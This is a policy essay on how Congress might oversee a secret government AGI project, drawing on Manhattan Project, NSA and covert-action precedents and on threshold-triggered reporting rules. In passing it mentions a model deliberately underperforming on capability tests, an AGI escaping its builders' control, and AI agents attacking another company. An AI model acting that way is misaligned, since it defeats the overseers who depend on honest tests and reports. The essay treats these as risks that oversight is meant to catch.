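A dispute in the House shows how easily these links can fail. Congressional investigators planned to interview Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 1 and 2 December 2026 about how its chips might have reached China despite export controls. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Republicans had excluded the Intelligence Committee and that Democrats said they had no part in the decision. Jim Himes, the committee's senior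 Democrat, blamed its Republican chairman. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes his argument that regular intelligence briefings made the committee "uniquely positioned" to question Huang. Sharing the work had the advantage that other members could still question him, but the people who had read the relevant intelligence could not.

### What "expanded intelligence committees" would mean

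One version of shared oversight would put the two intelligence committees in the lead and widen their jurisdiction. An Energy Department project run for scientific research might not count as an intelligence activity, so officials could argue that they had no duty to report it to these committees. Each chamber could change its rules to give its intelligence committee shared jurisdiction over any classified programme whose AI exceeds a stated level of ability, but Congress would have to pass a statute to extend the executive's duty to report.

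The Senate made smaller changes of this kind in 2004. It gave its Intelligence Committee the right to hold hearings on nominees for civilian intelligence posts that require confirmation, and it limited other committees' ability to alter bills that the Intelligence Committee sent them. A new resolution could add the director of an AGI project to those nominees if Congress made the post subject to Senate confirmation.

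Budget authority would be harder to obtain, because the Appropriations committees control the agencies' money, mostly through the defense appropriation. Section 504 of the National Security Act requires Congress to specifically authorize intelligence spending, which should give the intelligence committees leverage. But when Congress enacted no yearly intelligence authorization for fiscal years 2006 to 2009, its appropriation acts declared that the money counted as authorized, and the agencies kept operating.

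The 9/11 Commission suggested giving the Senate Intelligence Committee power over appropriations as well. In 2004 the Senate instead called for a new intelligence subcommittee within Appropriations, but the appropriators never created it. For an AGI project, Congress could try something narrower by letting the intelligence committee members who handle AI vote alongside appropriators on the project's budget line alone. The chairs of Appropriations would still have to agree to give up some control.

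An AI subcommittee would be the easiest change, because a committee can create one without a new law. The 2004 resolution is also a useful model. It created an oversight subcommittee, ended the Senate committee's eight-year term limit and funded a designated staff expert for each member. A similar AI subcommittee could keep members for many years and give each a cleared engineer. But if only this subcommittee saw the test records, the rest of Congress would again depend on a few people.

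### Why secret programmes get so little routine inspection

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of supervising an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, documents and visits, to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain, and intervenes when they do. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which leave much of the work of monitoring to other people. Patrols take up legislators' time with conduct nobody objects to and can miss what voters care about.

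Secrecy prevents most people who might notice a problem from reporting it. Hugging Face, a private company, could tell the public about the attack on it. If a classified system did similar damage inside a government network, the victims might be officials who could not legally discuss it. Congress would have to set up internal reporting channels or inspect the project regularly, which legislators have little incentive to do.

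Adding committees doesn't guarantee more oversight. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009), Sean Gailmard modelled legislators who must each spend resources to audit an agency but can all learn from one another's audits. Under some conditions, each waits for somebody else to do the work, and the agency faces less scrutiny than it would from a single overseer. For an AGI project, the remedy would be to assign each committee specific work in advance. For example, Armed Services might inspect plans for military use while Intelligence checks the laboratory's security.

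In a 2010 article, Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, and Julie Quinn compared intelligence oversight with oversight in other policy areas and found that these incentives are especially weak for intelligence. Few interest groups follow intelligence closely, and voters seldom reward a member for work they can't see. Zegart extended the argument in her 2011 book *Eyes on Spies*. She also argued that Congress had weakened its intelligence committees by imposing term limits, which deprived them of experience, and by leaving control of the money with appropriators.

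Her evidence gives reason to doubt that a merger would fix the problem, because members of a joint committee would face the same voters. It also weakens the case for strengthening existing committees, since Congress has known about these weaknesses for decades and has corrected only some of them. Members may put more effort into overseeing AI than into ordinary intelligence work. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. However, members can campaign on hearings about public AI products much more easily than on a secret inspection.

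### More committees, less influence

In *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin found that Congress had less policy influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved in oversight. They combined a 2007 and 2008 survey of federal executives about the influence of both institutions with measures of how many committees took part in oversight and of the policy views of agencies, committees and the President. They then analysed differences both between and within agencies.

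This is the best direct evidence against dividing the work among fourteen committees, particularly for a project that the President would control closely, but it has limits. The executives reported the influence they perceived, and the survey wasn't an experiment, so a controversial agency might have attracted both more committees and more White House attention. Clinton and his colleagues also measured influence over policy, not the ability to uncover facts. Having several committees might make it easier to discover that a test had failed, even if it made agreeing on a response harder.

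The Department of Homeland Security is the usual cautionary example of divided oversight. Congress created it in 2002 by combining 22 agencies, but many committees kept jurisdiction over the parts they already oversaw. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and later counts exceeded 100. When the Senate gave one committee responsibility for homeland security in 2004, it left airport security and the Coast Guard with the Commerce Committee and much of immigration with the Judiciary Committee.

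Officials must spend a lot of time satisfying so many overseers, and they can fairly complain about conflicting instructions. Dividing oversight among committees also makes it hard to pass a law covering the whole department. The House passed a full authorization in 2017, but the bill never became law. If the same happened to an AGI project, Congress would lose its regular chance to attach new conditions.

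An AGI project's work wouldn't be as scattered as that of a department that handles hurricanes, passports at the border and presidential security. Most of its fourteen committees would have jurisdiction over only one part of it, and secrecy would exclude many subcommittees. But even a few committees with strong claims to jurisdiction could block one another. If Armed Services wanted to speed up a military system while Energy wanted to stop its training, officials could follow whichever instruction they preferred and cite the disagreement as justification.

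### The select-committee proposals of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. According to Keith, the committee that Senator Ben Ray Luján proposed on 24 September would complement existing committees by holding hearings, recommending policies and coordinating work across the Senate. MeriTalk reported that Luján also wanted it to bring in technical expertise.

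Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that task forces and informal groups can't replace a body with its own expertise. These points apply well to an AGI project. But the new committee would need access to the project's records to coordinate the Senate's work on it. Without a right to enter the project's classified compartments, the committee could organise work on chatbots and data centres but could contribute little on the most secret system. It could also become an eighth Senate committee claiming jurisdiction.

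In November, during the contest for Senate Democratic leader, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to propose a select committee. He had not yet endorsed either of them. According to an Associated Press report of 20 November, carried by WFTV, he wanted to "consolidate the conversation" after a working group formed three years earlier had made too little progress. His priorities were outside evaluations of AI systems, national security and clear rules for companies. Van Hollen supported the idea but spoke of a joint committee.

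The likely committee chairs were less enthusiastic. Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the committee on health, education and labour, said Democrats must give AI priority whatever structure they choose. Even Ted Cruz, who objected to the plan, hoped for bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests he may prefer to work through them.

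Schumer's handling of government shutdowns and discontent among progressives were also issues in the leadership campaign, so it would be a mistake to treat his victory on 1 December as a vote on AI oversight. CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* counted only six colleagues who had publicly backed Van Hollen. In early December the Senate still had no select committee on AI.

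Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed a House select committee with Hakeem Jeffries in September, but some incoming chairs oppose one. According to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, the rules package in January will formally settle which select committees the House creates. Each standing committee will then submit an oversight plan to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Even without a new committee, leaders could use those plans to divide oversight of secret AI work, with classified details in a separate annex.

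### Sharing the records and naming a lead committee

The evidence suggests that several committees should be able to see the records, but that one committee in each chamber should have the main responsibility for writing the project's yearly authorization. This would preserve competing sources of information without requiring fourteen committees to agree on every condition. Those lead committees should keep that responsibility even if the President moves the project to another agency.

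The other committees would need access to the project's records, not just a promise of consultation. Project officials could place test results, incident reports and budget documents in one secure archive, open at the same time to designated members and cleared staff from every participating committee. Congress could authorize them by law to discuss the records with one another. If officials gave one committee a different account, staff from the others could then check it against the same documents.

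Secrecy would still limit how many people could take part. After the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the President to report covert actions, as many as eight committees received the reports. In 1980 Congress reduced the number to the two intelligence committees, partly because executive officials had complained about the risk of leaks. Officials would make the same complaint about an AGI project, and a plan that gave every member of fourteen committees access would be hard to defend.

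Access could be limited to a smaller group of 28 legislators if each of the fourteen committees chose one Democrat and one Republican. That is only ten more than sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Each legislator could bring a cleared expert, which would raise the total to 56. The House and Senate members would meet separately unless both chambers agreed otherwise, and each lead committee would write its own bill.

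The committees' chairs would have to accept this arrangement and share information that gives them influence. Leaders could negotiate it in January 2027, when they are already assigning members and settling the rules. But the House readopts its rules every two years, so without a supporting statute, its part of the agreement would need renewal in January 2029.

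## The case for executive control with limited briefings

Advocates of executive control think 28 legislators and 28 experts are far too many. They would have the President run the project through a director of his choice and tell only a few leaders of Congress about it. These would most likely be the Gang of Eight, which always includes four members of each party, plus the heads of the Appropriations committees if the project needed new money. Other members would learn of it when the President decided that secrecy no longer mattered.

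Supporters of executive control worry first about theft. A spy who copied an atomic bomb's design still needed reactors or enrichment plants to use it, but a spy who copied an AGI's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that nobody can take back stolen weights. She also cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help.

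News of the project could do harm even if the weights stayed safe. Barnett and Scher describe a possible world in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects to avoid falling behind, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to prepare for threats of military action, including nuclear strikes, from a rival that thinks the United States is close to success. A rival that knew less might not attack or speed up its own project. American officials reasoned similarly in 1942. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, they wanted to keep Germany from speeding up its own bomb programme or sabotaging theirs, and to use the weapon with the greatest possible surprise.

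Advocates of executive control also cite the Constitution. Article II makes the President commander in chief, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court traced his authority over national security information mainly to that role. Advocates add that a single commander can act faster than a group of committees. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise armies, make rules for them and control federal spending, so Presidents have always needed Congress to fund the weapons they command.

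The fear of sabotage is a better reason to limit briefings than the fear of theft. A legislator could repeat from memory one sentence about how close the project was to success, and that might be enough to alarm a rival into sabotaging it. The fear of theft justifies strict limits on who can access the computers, but a senator can read safety test results without access to the weights.

### How the Manhattan Project got its money

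The wartime bomb project is the best precedent for this position. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, President Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December 1942, and it eventually cost more than $2 billion. Officials first paid for it with money that Congress had voted for broader purposes. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, named two sources, the Army Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised the second fund himself. He and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had mentioned the project to the House subcommittee on military appropriations only in general terms, in closed sessions and off the record.

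By 1944 the project needed more money than officials could divert. On 18 February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson went to the Capitol with Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator. They told Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin, about the bomb. On 10 June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two senior appropriators, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

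Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how officials asked congressional leaders to hide the project's money in the military spending bill and discourage questions about it. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item.

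Senator Harry Truman had come close to the secret a year earlier, in June 1943, when his special committee on waste in defence spending began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was about to build its plutonium works. According to the Department of Energy's biographical page *Harry S. Truman*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility, and told him on the telephone that "you won't have to say another word to me". At some point the committee nevertheless decided to visit Pasco, and Patterson recorded that the War Department refused.

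Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to put off. He travelled to military sites at his own expense to look for waste, but the Army wouldn't let him into the one in Tennessee. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, members were hearing rumours of extravagance from constituents, and Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Patterson had just asked another House subcommittee to let the department transfer more money to the project. He told its members that the department had already spent $1.2 billion and declined to answer several of their other questions, and they didn't object.

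At a meeting with Patterson, Groves and two friendlier Republicans, Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told the three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project, but assured them that Bush and the country's best industrial companies supported it. Afterwards he recommended giving Engel a rough list of what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the main plants. Engel and a few colleagues visited the Tennessee site after Roosevelt's death. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson advises caution about Groves's stories.

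### What the wartime precedent supports

The arrangement achieved its aims. Congress paid for the bomb, Germany and Japan didn't learn enough to interfere, and a few leaders from both parties had at least heard what the money was for. The officials also concluded that they could no longer do without those leaders' consent, so the project was more than a purely executive secret.

As oversight, it achieved very little. Rayburn said that he had never heard of Bush before the meeting, and Thomas wrote that the word "fission" was new to him. Neither could have asked whether the bomb was likely to work or whether the plants were safe. They could judge only whether Stimson and Marshall seemed trustworthy, and Marshall's reputation made him very persuasive. The leaders also had to account for the secret later. Thomas (1944) asked Groves for a statement to help explain how the government had spent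 so much without Congress's knowledge. (An archive dates this letter to June 1944, but Thomas more likely wrote it after the bomb became public.)

The leaders also couldn't check the main reason for hurrying, which was officials' fear that Germany was ahead. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but no law required anyone to tell the seven leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. An AGI project would have the same problem if the officials who wanted to go faster also controlled the intelligence about China, because eight busy legislators would have no second source.

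Secrecy also failed against the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most after the war. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked at Los Alamos, passed it information about the bomb. When Truman hinted at the new weapon to Joseph Stalin in July 1945, Stalin already knew about it from his spies. Truman had been Vice President since January but did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died in April. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on 25 April, less than four months before he had to decide whether to use the bomb.

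Groves accepted security risks when he thought the project would gain from them. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, even though a counterintelligence officer suspected Oppenheimer of Communist ties. Groves later said speed had been "paramount". Advocates of limited briefings can reply that the bomb required Oppenheimer's skills but not a congressman's. That is true if finishing quickly is the only aim. But if an AGI could escape its builders' control or give a few officials enormous power, someone who can notice that the project should stop may be as valuable as another scientist.

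### Limited briefings after 2001

A more recent example better shows what a few leaders can do with a highly technical secret. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without warrants and to collect communications records in bulk. Officials briefed a small group, chiefly the leaders of the two intelligence committees, who could not discuss the programme with their staff. After a briefing on 17 July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that same day. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, without being able to consult staff or counsel, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

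The *New York Times* revealed the eavesdropping in December 2005. The following month, the Congressional Research Service concluded that it appeared to be intelligence collection rather than covert action, and that limiting the briefings to a few leaders therefore seemed inconsistent with the National Security Act. The administration disagreed. The same objection would apply to a domestic AGI project, so a President who wanted to brief only the Gang of Eight would need a new statute. Without one, the President would have to rely on a waived special access program.

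The CIA's interrogation programme followed a similar course. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the agency first briefed the committee's two leaders in September 2002, after it had begun using its harshest methods. It told the other members only in September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. The CIA disputed many of the report's findings. In February 2003 Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, advised the agency in writing not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations, but it destroyed them in 2005. Participants in the first briefings later disagreed about what they had heard. Representative Nancy Pelosi said that nobody had told her the CIA was already waterboarding a prisoner, while the agency's records suggested otherwise. A few senior committee aides had also attended, but their presence did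 not settle the dispute.

Defenders of both programmes fairly point out that several of the leaders who attended the briefings supported what they heard, and that most raised no formal objection. A leader who agrees to a secret programme has exercised some judgement. But the two who objected had no practical way to act on their objections. They couldn't tell their committees or commission an analysis, and they couldn't propose a law without revealing what it was meant to stop.

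Britain's Chevaline programme shows that a parliamentary system can have the same difficulty. Successive governments spent about £1 billion through the 1970s improving the country's Polaris nuclear missiles to get past Soviet defences. Only a few ministers made the decisions, and Parliament did not learn of the programme until January 1980.

### Who leaks

The case for telling so few people assumes that Congress leaks, and there is some evidence that it does, even from the war. Statecraft recounts Rayburn's story that he once saw one of the seven informed members looking guilty beside a reporter, who had apparently just heard the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't. In 2002 news organisations reported details of intercepted messages within hours of a closed briefing to the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks.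 The FBI investigated, but prosecutors charged nobody. In 2018 James Wolfe, a former security director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, but prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

The largest known losses of classified information have come from the executive branch and its contractors. Chelsea Manning was an Army analyst, Edward Snowden worked for an NSA contractor, and Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to Moscow, was a CIA officer. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had tipped off the *New York Times* about the warrantless surveillance. Officials also leak on purpose and blame legislators. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide, complained about congressional leaks to the committees investigating the Iran-Contra affair, citing press reports on the capture of the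 hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. *Newsweek* then disclosed that North had been one of its sources for that story.

This comparison is unfair to the executive branch in one way, because the executive employs nearly all the people who hold clearances. About four million people were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s, according to official counts, while Congress has 535 voting members and far fewer cleared staff than the agencies. A fairer comparison would use the rate of leaks per person with access, but there is no reliable public figure for it.

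How much limited briefings reduce the risk of a leak depends on how likely each person briefed is to leak. Suppose 5,000 people work on an AGI project, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking its central secret in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 39%. Adding 56 legislators and experts who are equally careful raises it to just under 40%. If each of the 56 were a hundred times likelier to leak than a project worker, it would rise to about 65%. Advocates of limited briefings therefore need to show that legislators are much worse at keeping secrets than engineers, contractors and officials. Edmondson's impression, however, is that senior members of the national security committees, who are the most likely to receive access, tend to "keep things closer to the chest".

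### An expert board as the main check

Some people who want the executive to run the project accept that eight legislators can't supervise it, and would put a board of specialists inside it. Hastings-Woodhouse's paper gives the most detailed version of this proposal. She takes no position on whether the government should start an AGI project, and asks only how to make one safer. An act of Congress would give the board authority to approve or refuse the project's most dangerous steps. Its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks, and would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors.

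The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before the project used the model internally, and whenever the project wanted to give the model new permissions, data or computing power. At each of these checkpoints the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. If they couldn't make the case, the project would have to wait. In one passage Hastings-Woodhouse requires a supermajority at every checkpoint. In another she only suggests that the project consider a supermajority for decisions that might be irreversible and a simple majority for the rest. Legislators would have to choose between these rules and specify in the statute how many votes a supermajority requires.

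Such a board would have much more power than its closest precedents. The Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in 1945, could only advise on the bomb, and its four scientific advisers weren't full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect nuclear weapons sites and demand a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence to a power plant, but it doesn't regulate the nuclear weapons programme.

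The proposal addresses Rockefeller's complaint because the people hearing the evidence would understand it. But such people would be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and she warns against treating a strong publication record as proof of the right expertise. Many of the best-qualified people would probably already be working for the project.

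Congress would play a large part in creating the board but a small one afterwards. It would pass the statute, and the Senate would confirm the President's nominees, as it does for the two nuclear bodies. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports of dangerous capabilities at set intervals and thresholds. She lists the board, officials chosen by the executive, and the project's audit and risk teams as recipients, but not Congress. She thinks existing auditors might also cover the project, including the Pentagon's inspector general, whose twice-yearly reports reach Congress, but she doubts they have the technical skill to test the project's safety work.

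The board would also judge only whether a step was technically safe. The rest of the government would still decide whether to use the AI against a rival or negotiate with one. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board this way partly to avoid concentrating power in it, but her paper sets aside the wider danger of concentrated power. Her list of emergencies does include an attempted coup by people within the project, and she suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses. Neither would help much if the President were behind the attempt, because the armed forces answer to him. A legislature has much more reason than a safety board to ask whose orders the system obeys.

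### Who could remove the board

Congress could not solve this problem by choosing the board's members itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not appoint officials who exercise significant authority in carrying out federal law, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that it may remove such officials only by impeachment. The President would therefore nominate the members, which leaves open whether he could also dismiss one who voted against him.

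For decades Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court let it protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause. The Court has since narrowed that protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it refused to extend the protection to an agency with a single director, and in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) it allowed the President to keep two dismissed members of independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. In December 2025 it heard arguments in *Trump v. Slaughter* about whether to overrule the 1935 decision. President Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson in June 2025 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's two models for appointing her board.

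A board that could halt the government's most important military technology would hold far more executive power than the Federal Trade Commission did in 1935, and would be harder to defend in court. Congress should draft the statute assuming that the President can dismiss any member at will. He would be strongly tempted to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may be impossible to make a convincing safety case for a very advanced model when the project is first able to train one. So an honest board would probably have to say no, perhaps for years, while officials warned that China was catching up.

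The voting rule could make dismissals less useful to a President. Suppose the board had five seats, with no more than three for one party, as the nuclear safety board does, and the statute required four votes to approve a step. Approval would then need at least one member from outside the President's party. The statute should require four votes even when seats are vacant. Otherwise a President could dismiss two opponents, leave their seats empty and win every vote three to nothing. If four votes were always required, the three remaining members could not approve a step until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement.

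Congress could reinforce the rule by forbidding the project to spend money on any step the board had not approved. A President might still claim that his power as commander in chief let him ignore the ban, and legislators could contest that claim only if they knew about it. The board should therefore have to send designated members of Congress every vote, safety case and dissent, and the President should have to give them his reasons before a board member's dismissal took effect. Courts might not enforce this duty on the President, but the dismissed member could still tell those legislators what the vote had been about.

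## The case for automatic notice when a capability threshold is crossed

Under a duty to send Congress the board's votes, legislators would receive nothing until the project asked the board for a decision. Supporters of automatic notice want a duty that begins earlier, when the AI system itself changes. Officials would have to tell Congress, without being asked, when the system crossed a capability threshold (a stated level of ability) or when another event listed in a statute occurred.

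The main argument for automatic notice is that a committee can only ask about what it suspects. Truman asked about land purchases near Pasco and Engel about spending in Tennessee because outsiders could see those things. An AI model that learns to do its researchers' work may leave no such sign, since it can run in the same building on the same chips as before. A statutory duty to give notice would also still apply if a less vigilant chair took over the committee.

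Setting the terms for notice early also helps, because no one yet knows whom a notice will embarrass. Once a system has gained a dangerous ability, its builders have strong reasons to call the evidence preliminary, and the President's allies in Congress have reasons to agree. A general duty to keep Congress informed allows that argument. But an official who misses a 48-hour deadline has broken a specific rule, and a cautious official can cite that rule when colleagues want to wait.

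Critics reply that a notice is not oversight, because legislators might fail to understand an accurate one, or might take a month without notices as proof that nothing had happened when the danger was of a kind nobody had listed. Both objections are sound, so the general duty should remain. But they don't justify relying on vigilance alone, because a committee that receives notices can still ask its own questions.

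### What sets the duty off

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's technical teams report at regular intervals (perhaps quarterly), whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list written in advance. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms. Under her proposal, the reports would stay within the executive branch, so a statute would have to add Congress as a recipient. The statute could also require a report whenever the system receives a new permission or an incident occurs.

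| Trigger | How it can misfire | How officials could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The test measures the wrong skill, or the model does badly on purpose | Postpone the test, or run it in a way that holds the model back |
| Computing power | A more efficient method produces a dangerous model below the limit | Split the training into smaller runs |
| New permission | Routine requests bury the important one | Grant very broad permissions at the start |
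| Incident | Notice arrives after the harm | Call the event a malfunction or an exercise |
| Calendar | An event just after one report waits for the next | Send vague reports on time |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative about danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety exercises. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required particular tests or reports of particular abilities. Effective compute is a better measure, and the size of the increase that triggers a report determines how often Congress would receive one. She found that OpenAI's rules called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind's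 at every sixfold rise. A project that raised its effective compute sixteenfold in a year would report four times under OpenAI's rule, twice under Anthropic's and once under Google DeepMind's.

Reporting on a fixed schedule requires no judgement about when to notify Congress, but it is slow. If reports are due every 90 days, Congress learns of an event that occurs at a random time an average of 45 days later.

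Permissions are easier to verify than abilities, because a person has to grant them and can sign and date the decision. Military law already requires notice of a similar decision. Under section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must tell the defense committees within 48 hours of making a foreign partner force eligible for armed protection by American troops. A duty to report new permissions would not apply when a system exceeded the ones it had, so a statute also needs to require notice of such incidents.

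Incidents pose a separate difficulty because the people responsible may not know what has happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A 48-hour reporting deadline counted from the attack would have expired before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

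Statutory definitions also go out of date. When Congress wrote section 130f in 2013, it required notice of certain lethal and capture operations "promptly", and it added the 48-hour limit three years later. Until 2021, the definition of a sensitive operation excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. Congress then removed that exclusion and added missions to free people held by hostile foreign forces. A list of AI capabilities would probably become outdated faster, so a statute should provide for regular revision.

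### Who decides, and when the clock starts

A precise threshold achieves little if the project alone decides whether it has been crossed. Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, for example, requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation." The operation must target a terrorist group or a country with which American forces are not openly fighting. It must also carry a medium or high risk on at least one measure, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, unless the Secretary chooses to report it anyway. If officials rated every risk as low, this section would not require them to notify Congress. It also exempts covert actions, which have their own reporting law.

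The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, which governs cost overruns on major weapons, has a better way to set the deadline for notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), a programme office that finds or expects a breach between quarterly reports must immediately tell its service's acquisition chief. The chief decides whether there is a breach, but has to notify Congress within 45 days of the office's first report, so taking longer to decide doesn't extend the deadline.

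An AGI statute could start the notice period when a responsible tester records a reasonable suspicion that a threshold has been crossed. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and let even junior technical staff halt a training run, with more senior approval required for each extension. The power to trigger a notice is much milder, since a false alarm would lead only to a classified message and some embarrassment.

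The deadline for notice has to be a fixed length of time. When a President gives no advance notice of a covert action, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires him to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited. In January 1986, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned of them from press reports that November. The Justice Department then concluded that the "vague phrase" about timeliness left him "wide discretion", and that he could keep the secret until he believed disclosure would not interfere with the operation's success.

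Informal promises had worked no better. In 1984, after the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, the CIA's director, William Casey, and the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed on reporting procedures known as the Casey Accords (Congressional Research Service, 2006). They signed an addendum in 1986, the same year Casey was concealing the Iran operation from the committee.

After the scandal, senators proposed a bill, S. 1721, that would have required notice within 48 hours of every finding. A *Draft statement* opposing the bill identified the fixed deadline as its main constitutional problem because it left no room for exceptional cases. Congress kept the phrase "timely fashion" when it rewrote the law in 1991. A President could raise the same objection to an AGI statute, but it would be weaker because a test result from a domestic laboratory is much further from diplomacy than a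 hostage negotiation is, and Congress pays for the laboratory. The 48-hour military rules provide some support for fixed deadlines, although they apply only to operations that have already taken place.

Speed isn't a serious obstacle. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. The State Department runs drills that aim to deliver such messages in under ten minutes. A project could prepare a short first notice that quickly and leave the analysis for later.

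### Recipients and contents

The military notices go to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The President may limit covert-action findings to the Gang of Eight, but the U.S. Code sets conditions that would be useful for AGI. He must give written reasons, tell the other members of the intelligence committees that a limited notice exists, and describe it to them in general terms. Every 180 days he must either open the finding to both committees or restate why he can't, though that interval is far too long for a technology that changes within weeks. He must also keep a record of which legislators were told and when. Such a record might have settled part of the later argument about who knew of the CIA's interrogations.

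The law should also specify what a notice must contain, or officials can comply with a single sentence. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* lists 17 items for a Nunn-McCurdy report, including the names of the officers in charge, the reasons for the cost increase and what those officers are doing about it. Even so, the Congressional Research Service found that some reports gave technical explanations while others just attributed the breach to cost growth. An AI notice should therefore include the raw test records, so that an engineer with a security clearance can check the summary against them.

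### The penalty for silence

Neither section 130f nor section 395 contains a penalty for missing the 48-hour deadline. The covert-action law bars spending until the President has signed a finding, but he can do that without telling Congress anything. Under Nunn-McCurdy, by contrast, if Congress doesn't receive the required report or certification, the Pentagon may not commit procurement, research or construction funds to a major contract under the programme. The ban ends only after Congress has had the documents for 30 days of continuous session.

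The Act also reverses the usual default. A breach is "critical" when a programme's unit cost rises at least 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. Section 4376 of title 10 of the U.S. Code then requires the Secretary to terminate the programme unless he certifies five things to Congress within 60 days of the date when the cost report is due:

- the programme is essential to national security;
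- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
- the new cost estimates are reasonable, in the judgement of the Pentagon's cost-assessment director;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control the costs.

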